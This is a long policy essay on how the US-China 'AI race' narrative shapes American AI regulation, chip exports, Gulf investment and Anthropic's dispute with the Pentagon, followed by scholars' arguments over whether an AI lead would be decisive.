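Leach found three shared beliefs. The first two are that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are doing necessary work and that their technology promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

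Her examples show how witnesses used American values to argue for light regulation. Rijul Gupta, who heads a deepfake-detection company, said that China's approach to technology is driven by the state, Europe's by rights, and America's, historically, by the market. He agreed that Congress should act but warned it against the Chinese approach. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than of the technology itself. The United States has strictly regulated medicines and aircraft for decades, but treating the market-driven approach as the American one makes a senator who wants strict rules seem to be importing a foreign system.

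Senators spoke in similar terms. Chris Coons of Delaware said that China wanted its AI to reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy".

Leach concludes that industry representatives set out the connection and senators then took it up. Her examples don't establish that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing, while William Dally of Nvidia, whom Leach quotes on preserving the American lead, testified at the third and Gupta at the fifth, so Coons could not have got the idea from their testimony. Leach also gives examples but not frequencies, so it is hard to judge how much of the 15 hours sounded like this. Some of it did not, such as Altman's proposal at the first hearing for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. The study shows that witnesses and senators shared a vocabulary that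 made some kinds of regulation sound un-American, but not who learned it from whom.

### How the narrative works against rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy that grows out of this vocabulary the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters hold that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a state should win first and regulate afterwards. Abiri does not argue about whether the rivalry is real. He asks whether the sacrifice would pay off if it were, and answers that three things would have to be true:

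1. The lead that a country gains by deregulating lasts.
2. Regulation slows companies enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

He rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a public ranking of chatbots on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Against the third, he argues that weak rules leave everyone more exposed to AI-generated disinformation, biological weapons and eventually loss of control, whoever is ahead. His case against the second, that good rules often help innovation, is weaker. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental law, and a car maker meeting an emissions standard is in a rather different position from an AI company delaying a release.

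Abiri documents the narrative's use in domestic debates over AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a 2025 hearing that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with "European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban, but it never became law.

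The same reasoning makes each power wary of international limits that might restrict it more than its rival. The US rejected calls for a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it. China endorses general principles of responsible AI but warns against any framework that might contain its progress. Abiri thinks this wariness explains why international agreements require so little. The countries that signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety made only one firm commitment, which was to meet again, and the G7's reporting scheme for advanced models is voluntary.

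The race narrative also affects Chinese advocates of safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. Beijing had already loosened some rules. Its 2023 regulations on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

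Race language can also support regulation. Joe Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, and in the same speech warned that AI could bring new threats without safeguards. In its 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic cited China's progress as a reason for the government to build up its ability to test powerful models. Abiri lists this submission alongside OpenAI's and Google's as an example of national security framing. It is one, but the government testing Anthropic requested is also a form of oversight.

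### From all humanity to the nation

The companies did not always talk this way. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity, and promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to AGI first. The charter set no condition about the project's nationality. In the 2025 submission, OpenAI wanted "American-led AI" to prevail over the autocratic AI of a Chinese Communist Party it described as determined to overtake America by 2030. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and said in a blog post that month that democracies should lead in a global competition. Zuckerberg went jogging in Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors.

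The change is clear in public statements, but Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials suggests that OpenAI told different audiences different things from early on. There are also innocent explanations. Chinese models were far behind in 2018 and close by 2025, so a company might sincerely have begun to worry about them. Governments had also become large customers, and they buy for national reasons.

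Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using the prospect of Chinese AGI as the justification. This would explain why competitors that agree on little else make similar requests of Washington. OpenAI and Google, for example, could not plausibly ask Congress for help taking each other's customers.

### Companies on opposite sides

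AI companies have different interests in the race narrative, and they disagree about whether winning requires tighter export controls. Nvidia called the controls "misguided", and new restrictions in 2025 were expected to cost it about $8 billion in sales in one quarter. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also opposed tightening them. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

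Each of these positions suits the company that holds it, so the first test gives the same reason to suspect both sides. Nvidia also used the language of winning, arguing that America "wins" by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. The government has since allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Phenomenal World (2025) describes an earlier consensus that put security ahead of selling key technology to rivals. It attributes the breakdown of that consensus partly to technology executives who could earn no more from the controls and were looking abroad.

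People can use the race narrative to argue for selling chips to China or for withholding them, so something else must determine which policy they choose. It may be commercial interest, or it may be their forecasts about AGI, which would matter even to an official with no financial stake. If AGI is two years away and the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage, withholding chips makes sense. If AGI is far off, as several of Trump's advisers believed, it may be better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware.

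Anthropic is hard to reconcile with most accounts of how the industry uses China to escape regulation, because it warns about China and also asks for binding rules on itself. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers, including Anthropic, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

### Officials with reasons of their own

The Biden administration introduced its sweeping chip controls in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The controls cost American chip companies sales, so they are difficult to explain as a favour to industry. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes the framing largely to governments' security thinking, but also reports the charge that it benefits technology firms and defence contractors.

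Liu's history shows how closely the two overlapped. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was one of the small group behind the 2022 controls. Members of that group had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and at the White House science office. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded the Georgetown centre and placements for AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It had also given OpenAI $30 million, and it has close links with Anthropic. But the foundation does not profit from chip controls as a contractor profits from a contract. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder,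 so her account of its influence is at least not self-serving.

The commission's report is the best-documented route from industry to policy, because the record shows the recommendation, the people and the decision in sequence. But officials who had watched China's military modernise might have imposed the controls without the report. To show that lobbying changed a decision, a researcher would need drafts that changed after a meeting, or officials willing to say what persuaded them. Public statements can establish who had access, what they asked for and what they received.

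Public statements are weak evidence of motive, because a believer and a cynic would say the same things. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison makes it plausible that the industry is doing the same, but does not show that it is.

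### Karpf's objection to Amodei

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a plan for slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, replied within days in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects that each of the proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf argues that Amodei has consistently called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage by making competitors adopt practices it already follows. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned public share sale.

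Karpf's best argument is about the independent evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned the same, the money would come from people with a large stake in the company. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

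An interested party can still be right, and Karpf calls Amodei's proposals "potentially good ideas". His objection applies more strongly to decisions about the details, such as who appoints the inspectors, what they may publish and what happens to a company that fails an inspection. A legislature could keep the plan but take those decisions away from Anthropic by writing the inspections into law and funding them with a levy on every AI company.

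## Whether democratic values limit those who invoke them

Since 2025 the American government and the country's leading AI companies have several times had to choose between democratic values and money, customers or military convenience. In each case outsiders can see what they gave up, and whether they judged a friendly autocracy by the standard they apply to China.

### Chips for the Gulf monarchies and China

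President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and reached AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), two monarchies that allow no organised opposition. That November, the US Commerce Department let G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department said in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance". Phenomenal World (2026) connects the Saudi purchases to a pledge to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States.

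In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the office that runs American export controls, went further and moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now import advanced chips without a licence for each purchase. According to the law firm Steptoe, their approval lapses in April 2027 unless the bureau acts. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, can also bring chips into the country without a licence.

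The bureau gave several reasons, none of them about how the UAE treats its own people. Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026) lists the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American security interests, including the military operation Epic Fury. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) adds Emirati commitments to protect sensitive American technology, and The Edge Singapore reports that the notice also cited more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment.

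Whether the democratic-lead claim forbids such sales depends on which danger one has in mind. The UAE is in no position to overtake the United States, and Amodei ranks autocracies that only host large data centres well below China as a threat, because running frontier models does not enable a country to develop them. But a government can use the models to watch its citizens without being able to develop them. The American organisation Freedom House gives the UAE 18 out of 100 for political freedom. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes links between G42 and ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for surveillance. A former G42 engineer told Wired that AI had analysed all the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government considered suspicious. If surveillance in Xinjiang is a reason to keep chips from China,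 ToTok should at least have been an obstacle for G42.

Defenders of the Gulf deals argue that the chips strengthen the democratic side against its main rival. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) calls Gulf computing a "force multiplier" for American AI, because the region's data centres would be commercially and technically tied to American companies and could outpace the spread of Chinese AI into the Middle East, Africa and South Asia. Axios' *Why the Middle East is a hub for AI investment* (2025) reports that Washington was expected to impose strict controls to keep the hardware from reaching China or Russia, although both Gulf states have close ties to Beijing. Amodei accepts that such data centres could help democracies compete, particularly if companies from democratic countries control them, but on balance he advises caution about putting very large ones where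 the rule of law is weak.

This is a respectable strategic argument, but it makes the UAE's form of government irrelevant so long as the UAE is on the right side. It is also weak on security, which was why Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the clusters built in America. Iranian attacks have since damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Work on the Abu Dhabi campus has nevertheless continued, as Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. The developer expected to deliver the first 200 of a planned 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026.

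The rule on chips for China conflicts with the claim more directly, since China is the autocracy that the claim's advocates most want to hold back. Until January 2026, American officials reviewed applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China with a presumption of denial. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, reports that they now decide case by case. The change covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, but exporters must still apply for approval.

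If democracies need to lead in AI, the United States should have kept refusing to sell advanced chips to China. Amodei compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who buy American hardware will stay dependent on it. Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever America sells, so the sales would only help it through the years when it is short of chips. Even the White House's David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200. If China won't buy the chips, it won't become dependent on them, and if it does buy them, it gets more computing power during the period that Amodei considers critical.

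### Gulf money in American AI companies

Anthropic turned down Saudi investment in 2024, citing national security. In July 2025 Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told his staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar after all. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that without this capital it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He acknowledged that the deals would enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

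Anthropic later took investment from Gulf state funds. In September 2025 it named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 and joined a $65 billion round in May, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both MGX and G42. MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI has gone further, announcing in 2025 that it would use a gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus.

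The democratic-lead claim does not strictly forbid a company from taking a dictator's money, but it does require that the dictator gain no control over powerful AI. Amodei set the same limit. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he insisted the investments be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that the investors would get no leverage. He also doubted that this limit would hold, writing that investors who might join future rounds would have "some soft power" and that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other things. He blamed a "race to the bottom" in which AI companies gained by getting closer to Gulf governments, and regretted that Anthropic had to respond to it alone.

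Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who generally agrees with restricting chip exports, told The Intercept that the Emirati stake makes Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere conviction. But Amodei's memo to his staff is the kind of private evidence that critics of AI policy seldom have, and it doesn't show that those arguments are a pretext. He called the investors dictators and worried about their influence, which a cynic would have had little reason to do when writing to his own staff. He appears to hold roughly the same view of autocracy in private as in public. He was less worried about seeming inconsistent, which he dismissed as a "Comms Headache" caused by commentators who misunderstood the issues.

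The memo does show how the claim can justify exceptions to itself. If the worst outcome is that autocracies take the lead, then anything that keeps a democratic company at the frontier seems worth a moral compromise, including taking an autocrat's money. The arguments for data centres in Abu Dhabi and for chip sales to China likewise concede something to an autocracy for the sake of the lead, and the claim sets no limit on such concessions. Anthropic could answer this by publishing limits, such as a cap on the share that autocracies' state funds may own and a ban on giving them board seats or special access to its models. According to The Intercept, the Emirati stake is probably small and its influence limited, which is some reassurance for now.

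### The limits Amodei proposes for democracies

Amodei answers the charge of a double standard in most detail in *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026. He ranks the actors who might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power by severity, and puts democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of both autocracies with data centres and AI companies such as his own. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop soldiers and spies from turning on the public, but AI tools need so few people to run them that a government could get around these safeguards. He adds that some of the safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

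His rule is that a democracy should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make it more like its autocratic adversaries. He applies it to four uses:

- **Domestic mass surveillance** is entirely illegitimate.
- **Mass propaganda** aimed at a government's own people is also entirely illegitimate.
- **Fully autonomous weapons** have legitimate uses, for instance in defending Ukraine, but need extreme care, because a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.
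- **Strategic decision-making by AI** also has legitimate uses and needs similar scrutiny.

He does not think existing American law is enough. He argues that the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would therefore support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. Once democracies had accepted such limits, he would use the precedent to build an international taboo and treat the worst abuses as crimes against humanity.

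Amodei's proposed limits are a real attempt to treat like cases alike, but they have gaps. The two absolute prohibitions protect a country's own population, but abroad he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which could involve extensive surveillance and propaganda. Anthropic is also already supplying AI to American defence and intelligence agencies before the laws he wants exist. Until they do, the limits depend on Anthropic's contracts with the government, and within weeks of the essay's publication the government asked the company to give up those limits.

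### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude to spy on Americans en masse or to wage "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

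Trump also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action. The supply-chain label had usually applied to foreign adversaries. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* described its use against an American company as almost unprecedented.

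If premise 4 is right that democracies can be trusted with powerful AI because they limit themselves, the government should have been willing to accept a limit, in the contract or in law, on surveilling its own citizens. The Pentagon replied that law and military policy already covered what Anthropic was asking for. It also has a serious democratic argument on its side, since voters elect a president and Congress to decide how the army fights, and nobody elected Anthropic. Altman made a similar point, saying it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms, a remark that Fortune (2026) read as aimed at Anthropic. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the main issue was trust, and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

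But the example of recorded conversations shows why "any lawful use" might permit what Anthropic feared. Deference to elected officials is also a reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, not to punish the first one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this argument, saying that a government that doesn't trust a model can just stop buying it.

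The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the designations as unlawful retaliation and blocked both the government-wide ban and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", she wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She pointed out that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

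A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted reasonably and rejected the charge of retaliation. It took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important military operation. On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

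For now the Pentagon excludes Claude, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other federal business. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), but the company still raised $65 billion after the blacklisting. The Intercept argues that the dispute gave Anthropic a marketing advantage over its rivals. That may be true, but a company seeking only publicity could have found a cheaper way to get it.

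Anthropic's prohibition on domestic surveillance is better evidence of democratic values than its prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. It objects to the weapons mainly because it considers AI too unreliable to control them safely today, an objection that better models could remove. Its objection to domestic surveillance, that it violates fundamental rights, does not depend on the quality of the technology. Even so, the contract protected "Americans" and had no equivalent clause for people elsewhere.

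### From "democracy" to "dominance"

The White House has stopped making most of the promises critics would judge it by. Joe Biden's officials talked about both American leadership and democratic values. The 2025 AI Action Plan instead uses the language of winning and dominance, and the Commerce Department justified the Gulf licences in the same terms.

The claim that democracies should lead in AI treats the lead as a means to protect free societies, so an advocate of the claim would need the government to explain what the lead is for. Dominance does not imply that purpose, and a country could dominate AI while becoming less free. A defender of the White House can reply that the United States is a democracy whatever words its officials use, so American dominance would in practice be a democratic lead. The defender can add that speaking plainly of national interest is less self-righteous, and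 Hans Morgenthau might have preferred it to a moral crusade.

The new language also makes it harder for critics to show that democracy is a cover for dominance, since an official who openly says he wants dominance is not hiding it. Selling chips to an absolute monarchy is inconsistent with a promise to defend democracy, but not with a promise to make the world run on American technology. The charge applies better to companies that still ask for government help in democracy's name but leave the results in the hands of an administration that seldom mentions democracy. It also applies to the Action Plan's remaining promise to counter "authoritarian influence", which is hard to reconcile with the Gulf sales.

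### Whether American institutions can carry the premise

In any democracy, an AI lead secured in democracy's name passes to whatever government holds office. The chips, data centres and models that American companies build in 2026 will be available to the president who takes office in 2029, and Amodei's voluntary limits will bind that president no more than they bound Hegseth. Critics add that American institutions are already too strained to rely on. The Intercept says Trump is carrying out "a full-on authoritarian takeover", ignoring court orders and putting loyalists in charge of the military and federal law enforcement, but the passage is an appeal for donations and offers no evidence. More sober evidence comes from a federal judge's finding that the administration unlawfully punished a company for its views on AI safety.

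The usual reply is that imperfect courts, elections and newspapers still differ in kind from one-party rule. The Anthropic case supports this. The company refused a military demand, sued, and won a 59-page judgment against the government. Reporters published its chief executive's embarrassing memo. Members of Congress have proposed tighter chip controls while the administration loosens them. No Chinese AI company could take the People's Liberation Army to court over surveillance and expect a judge to call the government's security argument empty. The reply seems right as a comparison between the United States and China in 2026.

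It is less convincing as a forecast about a government that has powerful AI. Almost six months passed between Hegseth's designation and Lin's August ruling, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude is still in force. On the day of that ruling or soon after, a Pentagon official announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). The official may not have been defying the court, since the second designation remained valid. But the judges in Washington gave the executive the benefit of the doubt on national security, and under the race narrative, more and more of AI policy counts as national security. Court orders also work only if officials carry them out, and a government with powerful AI could need officials less.

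The objection from democratic decline therefore shows that the institutions described in premise 4 have to survive AI as well as control it, but not that the American and Chinese governments are equally dangerous. Someone who accepts both points can still prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but has reason to want binding limits on the American government before the lead becomes large, because a government with a decisive advantage would have little need to accept them.

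### Sorting the cases

Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans is the clearest case of a company accepting a real loss for a democratic value. Anthropic knew it risked losing a powerful customer, and a competitor was ready to replace it. It kept its position even after the government carried out its threat. The refusal is hard to explain if democratic language is only a sales technique, though it doesn't prove that the rest of Anthropic's argument is sound.

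OpenAI's record is closer to functional cover. In 2024 Altman called for American data centres and an American-led coalition, arguing that the alternative was authoritarian AI. OpenAI then chose Abu Dhabi for its first large foreign data centre and has taken money from a fund chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. Altman may sincerely believe that American control of the site makes this consistent with his argument. OpenAI could strengthen that defence by publishing what Emirati agencies are allowed to do with its models and what it would do if they broke the terms.

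The US government's chip policies are inconsistent with the claim that democracies should lead in AI, and the easing of sales to China is the most inconsistent. But they are poor examples of democratic rhetoric used as cover for dominance, because the White House justified the Gulf sales by citing dominance, investment and military cooperation. The policies do show that democratic values did little to restrain the government. A company that cites those values when asking this government for support should expect the government to use any resulting lead for its own purposes.

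Anthropic's Gulf investments are ambiguous evidence of whether democratic values limit the company. Amodei gave up a principle the company had followed a year earlier and kept a narrower one about control. If an Emirati investor asks for something the narrower principle forbids, Anthropic will have to choose between the principle and the money, and the public may not hear about it unless another memo leaks. The Pentagon's conduct is ambiguous for a different reason. It refused to accept a written limit on surveillance, but it might have refused just to keep a contractor from dictating its operations, even if it had no plans to spy on Americans. Congress could test this by putting the limit into law and seeing whether the Pentagon objects.

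## Whether a lead in AI would decide the balance of power

The second premise of the democratic-lead claim is that a lead in AI brings power, perhaps decisive power. Promises about how a democracy would use the lead matter only if it does bring power. For an American lead to bring power over China, it would have to last long enough for the United States to turn it into economic or military strength, and that strength would have to be useful against a rival with nuclear weapons. Several scholars of international relations doubt that these conditions would be met, but they argue mostly from the history of older technologies, and AI that improves itself might not follow that history.

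### How electricity changed armies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the fullest alternative to the idea that whoever invents a technology first will dominate. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Economists define these as technologies that keep improving for a long time, have uses almost everywhere, and bring their full benefits only after people change other things to suit them. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for instance, saved very little energy. The large gains came only after factories got rid of the shafts and belts that carried power from one central engine, and gave each machine its own motor. Ding concludes that a country gains power from such a technology more by adopting it quickly and widely than by inventing it.

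*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) traces how armed forces adopted electricity. Engineers had the dynamo by 1871 and the steam turbine generator by 1884. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899, but took about fifteen years to fully integrate it because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, which depends on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, became important only in the Second World War. In 1942 Britain founded a corps to maintain its army's electrical and mechanical equipment, which had 158,000 officers and men by May 1945. By 1960, electrical installations made up 30% of the cost of a British warship. Much of the benefit came from communications, transport and more productive factories, and less from new weapons.

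Ding and Dafoe also explain why some armies gained more from electricity than others. An army needs thousands of electricians and reliable suppliers, most of which it has to find in the civilian economy. Russia was a pioneer in jamming enemy radio in 1904 and made excellent electric mines, but it had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow detailed Russian marching orders sent by radio, and took 100,000 prisoners. To check whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology that needs fewer specialists, and found the Russian navy much closer to the British one. The comparison is clever but imperfect, since Russia's submarines depended on German engines, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single historical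 case is limited evidence.

The current wave of AI began in the early 2010s. If it follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until about the 2050s, although Ding and Dafoe allow that countries may now be adopting new technologies faster. A lead would still have value under their theory. They argue against scholars who expect poorer or less advanced armies to catch up quickly, and a country with a large supply of AI engineers might stay ahead for decades. But its advantage would come from its universities and ordinary companies, and which laboratory reached AGI first would matter much less.

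### Ding's reply to Anthropic

Two weeks after Anthropic published its *2028* paper, Ding applied the theory to it in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He compares the company to a church and its forecasts to prophecies of the end times. The comparison is a little unfair, but his objections are specific.

The first is about timing. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and the paper now gives 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has heard throughout that AGI was two years away. That record is a reason to be suspicious of the new date but doesn't refute it, because a forecast that has repeatedly been wrong can still come true. His point about policy is stronger. Export controls slow China now, but they also push it to build its own chip industry and to move its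 supply chains out of American reach. Those effects hardly matter if AI will shift the balance of power within two years, but they could outweigh the benefit of the controls if the shift takes ten years or more.

Ding's second objection is about the speed of adoption. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years", citing the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. He thinks a better guide to how adoption works is an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's sloppy work, and their main job became designing the environments and feedback loops in which AI agents operate. An army would have to reorganise in the same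 way on a far larger scale.

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years working between the American and Chinese industries, writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for its most sensitive work. He adds that reports suggest it planned its recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. A laboratory's lead of a few months gives little advantage to a military using models that old. But Graylin also says that Chinese agencies face far fewer delays, and if he is right, Anthropic has good reason to worry about a rival with equally good models.

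Anthropic does predict that China would win on adoption if its models were about as good as American ones, and this is the third claim that Ding disputes. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it invents or copies technologies better than it spreads them. It has giant cloud computing companies, such as Alibaba, but Chinese businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. Ding also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its army and its civilian industry. Graylin reads China's record almost the opposite way. He points out that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and that one Chinese chatbot, ByteDance's Doubao, has more than 100 million daily users. Perhaps Chinese factories adopt technology quickly while offices are slow to do so. But critics of the race narrative can't use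 both arguments. If Ding is right, the United States could lose its lead in models without falling behind in adoption. Graylin's view implies that the United States has been competing on models when adoption matters more, and that Anthropic's fear of Chinese adoption is reasonable.

Finally, Ding objects that the paper offers only two futures, one American and one authoritarian, when companies already mix the two countries' technology. Perplexity, an American AI company, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. He also doubts that the spread of Chinese AI would entrench repression around the world, and compares this fear to the old American hope that the internet would make countries democratic. The comparison is a reason to doubt that software spreads a form of government, but it is weaker against the third premise of the democratic-lead claim, which concerns what the Chinese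 government would deliberately do. Ding himself considers AI surveillance a serious concern. He also sees some validity in Anthropic's warning that Beijing would get early access to a Chinese model able to find flaws in American infrastructure, because China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might apply to its AI laboratories.

### Leads that leak

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Joe Biden, accepts that the United States and China are rivals in AI but rejects the metaphor of a race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he writes that they are competing simultaneously over the best models, chips and data centres, the standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies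 about 10%, but the two countries' best models are already nearly equal at everyday work such as summarising documents or writing routine code. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" world with two AI powers, in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines.

Kahl still thinks a lead matters. He warns that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China could help Chinese companies gain ground, so a person can support export controls without believing that the AI race will end with a winner.

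Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no endpoint like the Moon landing, because each side will keep adding capabilities and the other will keep copying them. In their view, a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Arbel and Tokson say officials should tell the public if this is what they mean by winning.

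Arbel and Tokson's best evidence for copying is the history of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Competitors had learned from o1's release that the approach worked, so they knew where to put their effort. This is a harder problem for Anthropic than theft or distillation, because better security can prevent theft but can't hide the fact that a product works. The Dutch lead in chipmaking machines and the American lead in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, but Arbel and Tokson attribute this to expensive factories and to skills that engineers can't easily write down. They argue that AI methods spread much more easily, through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

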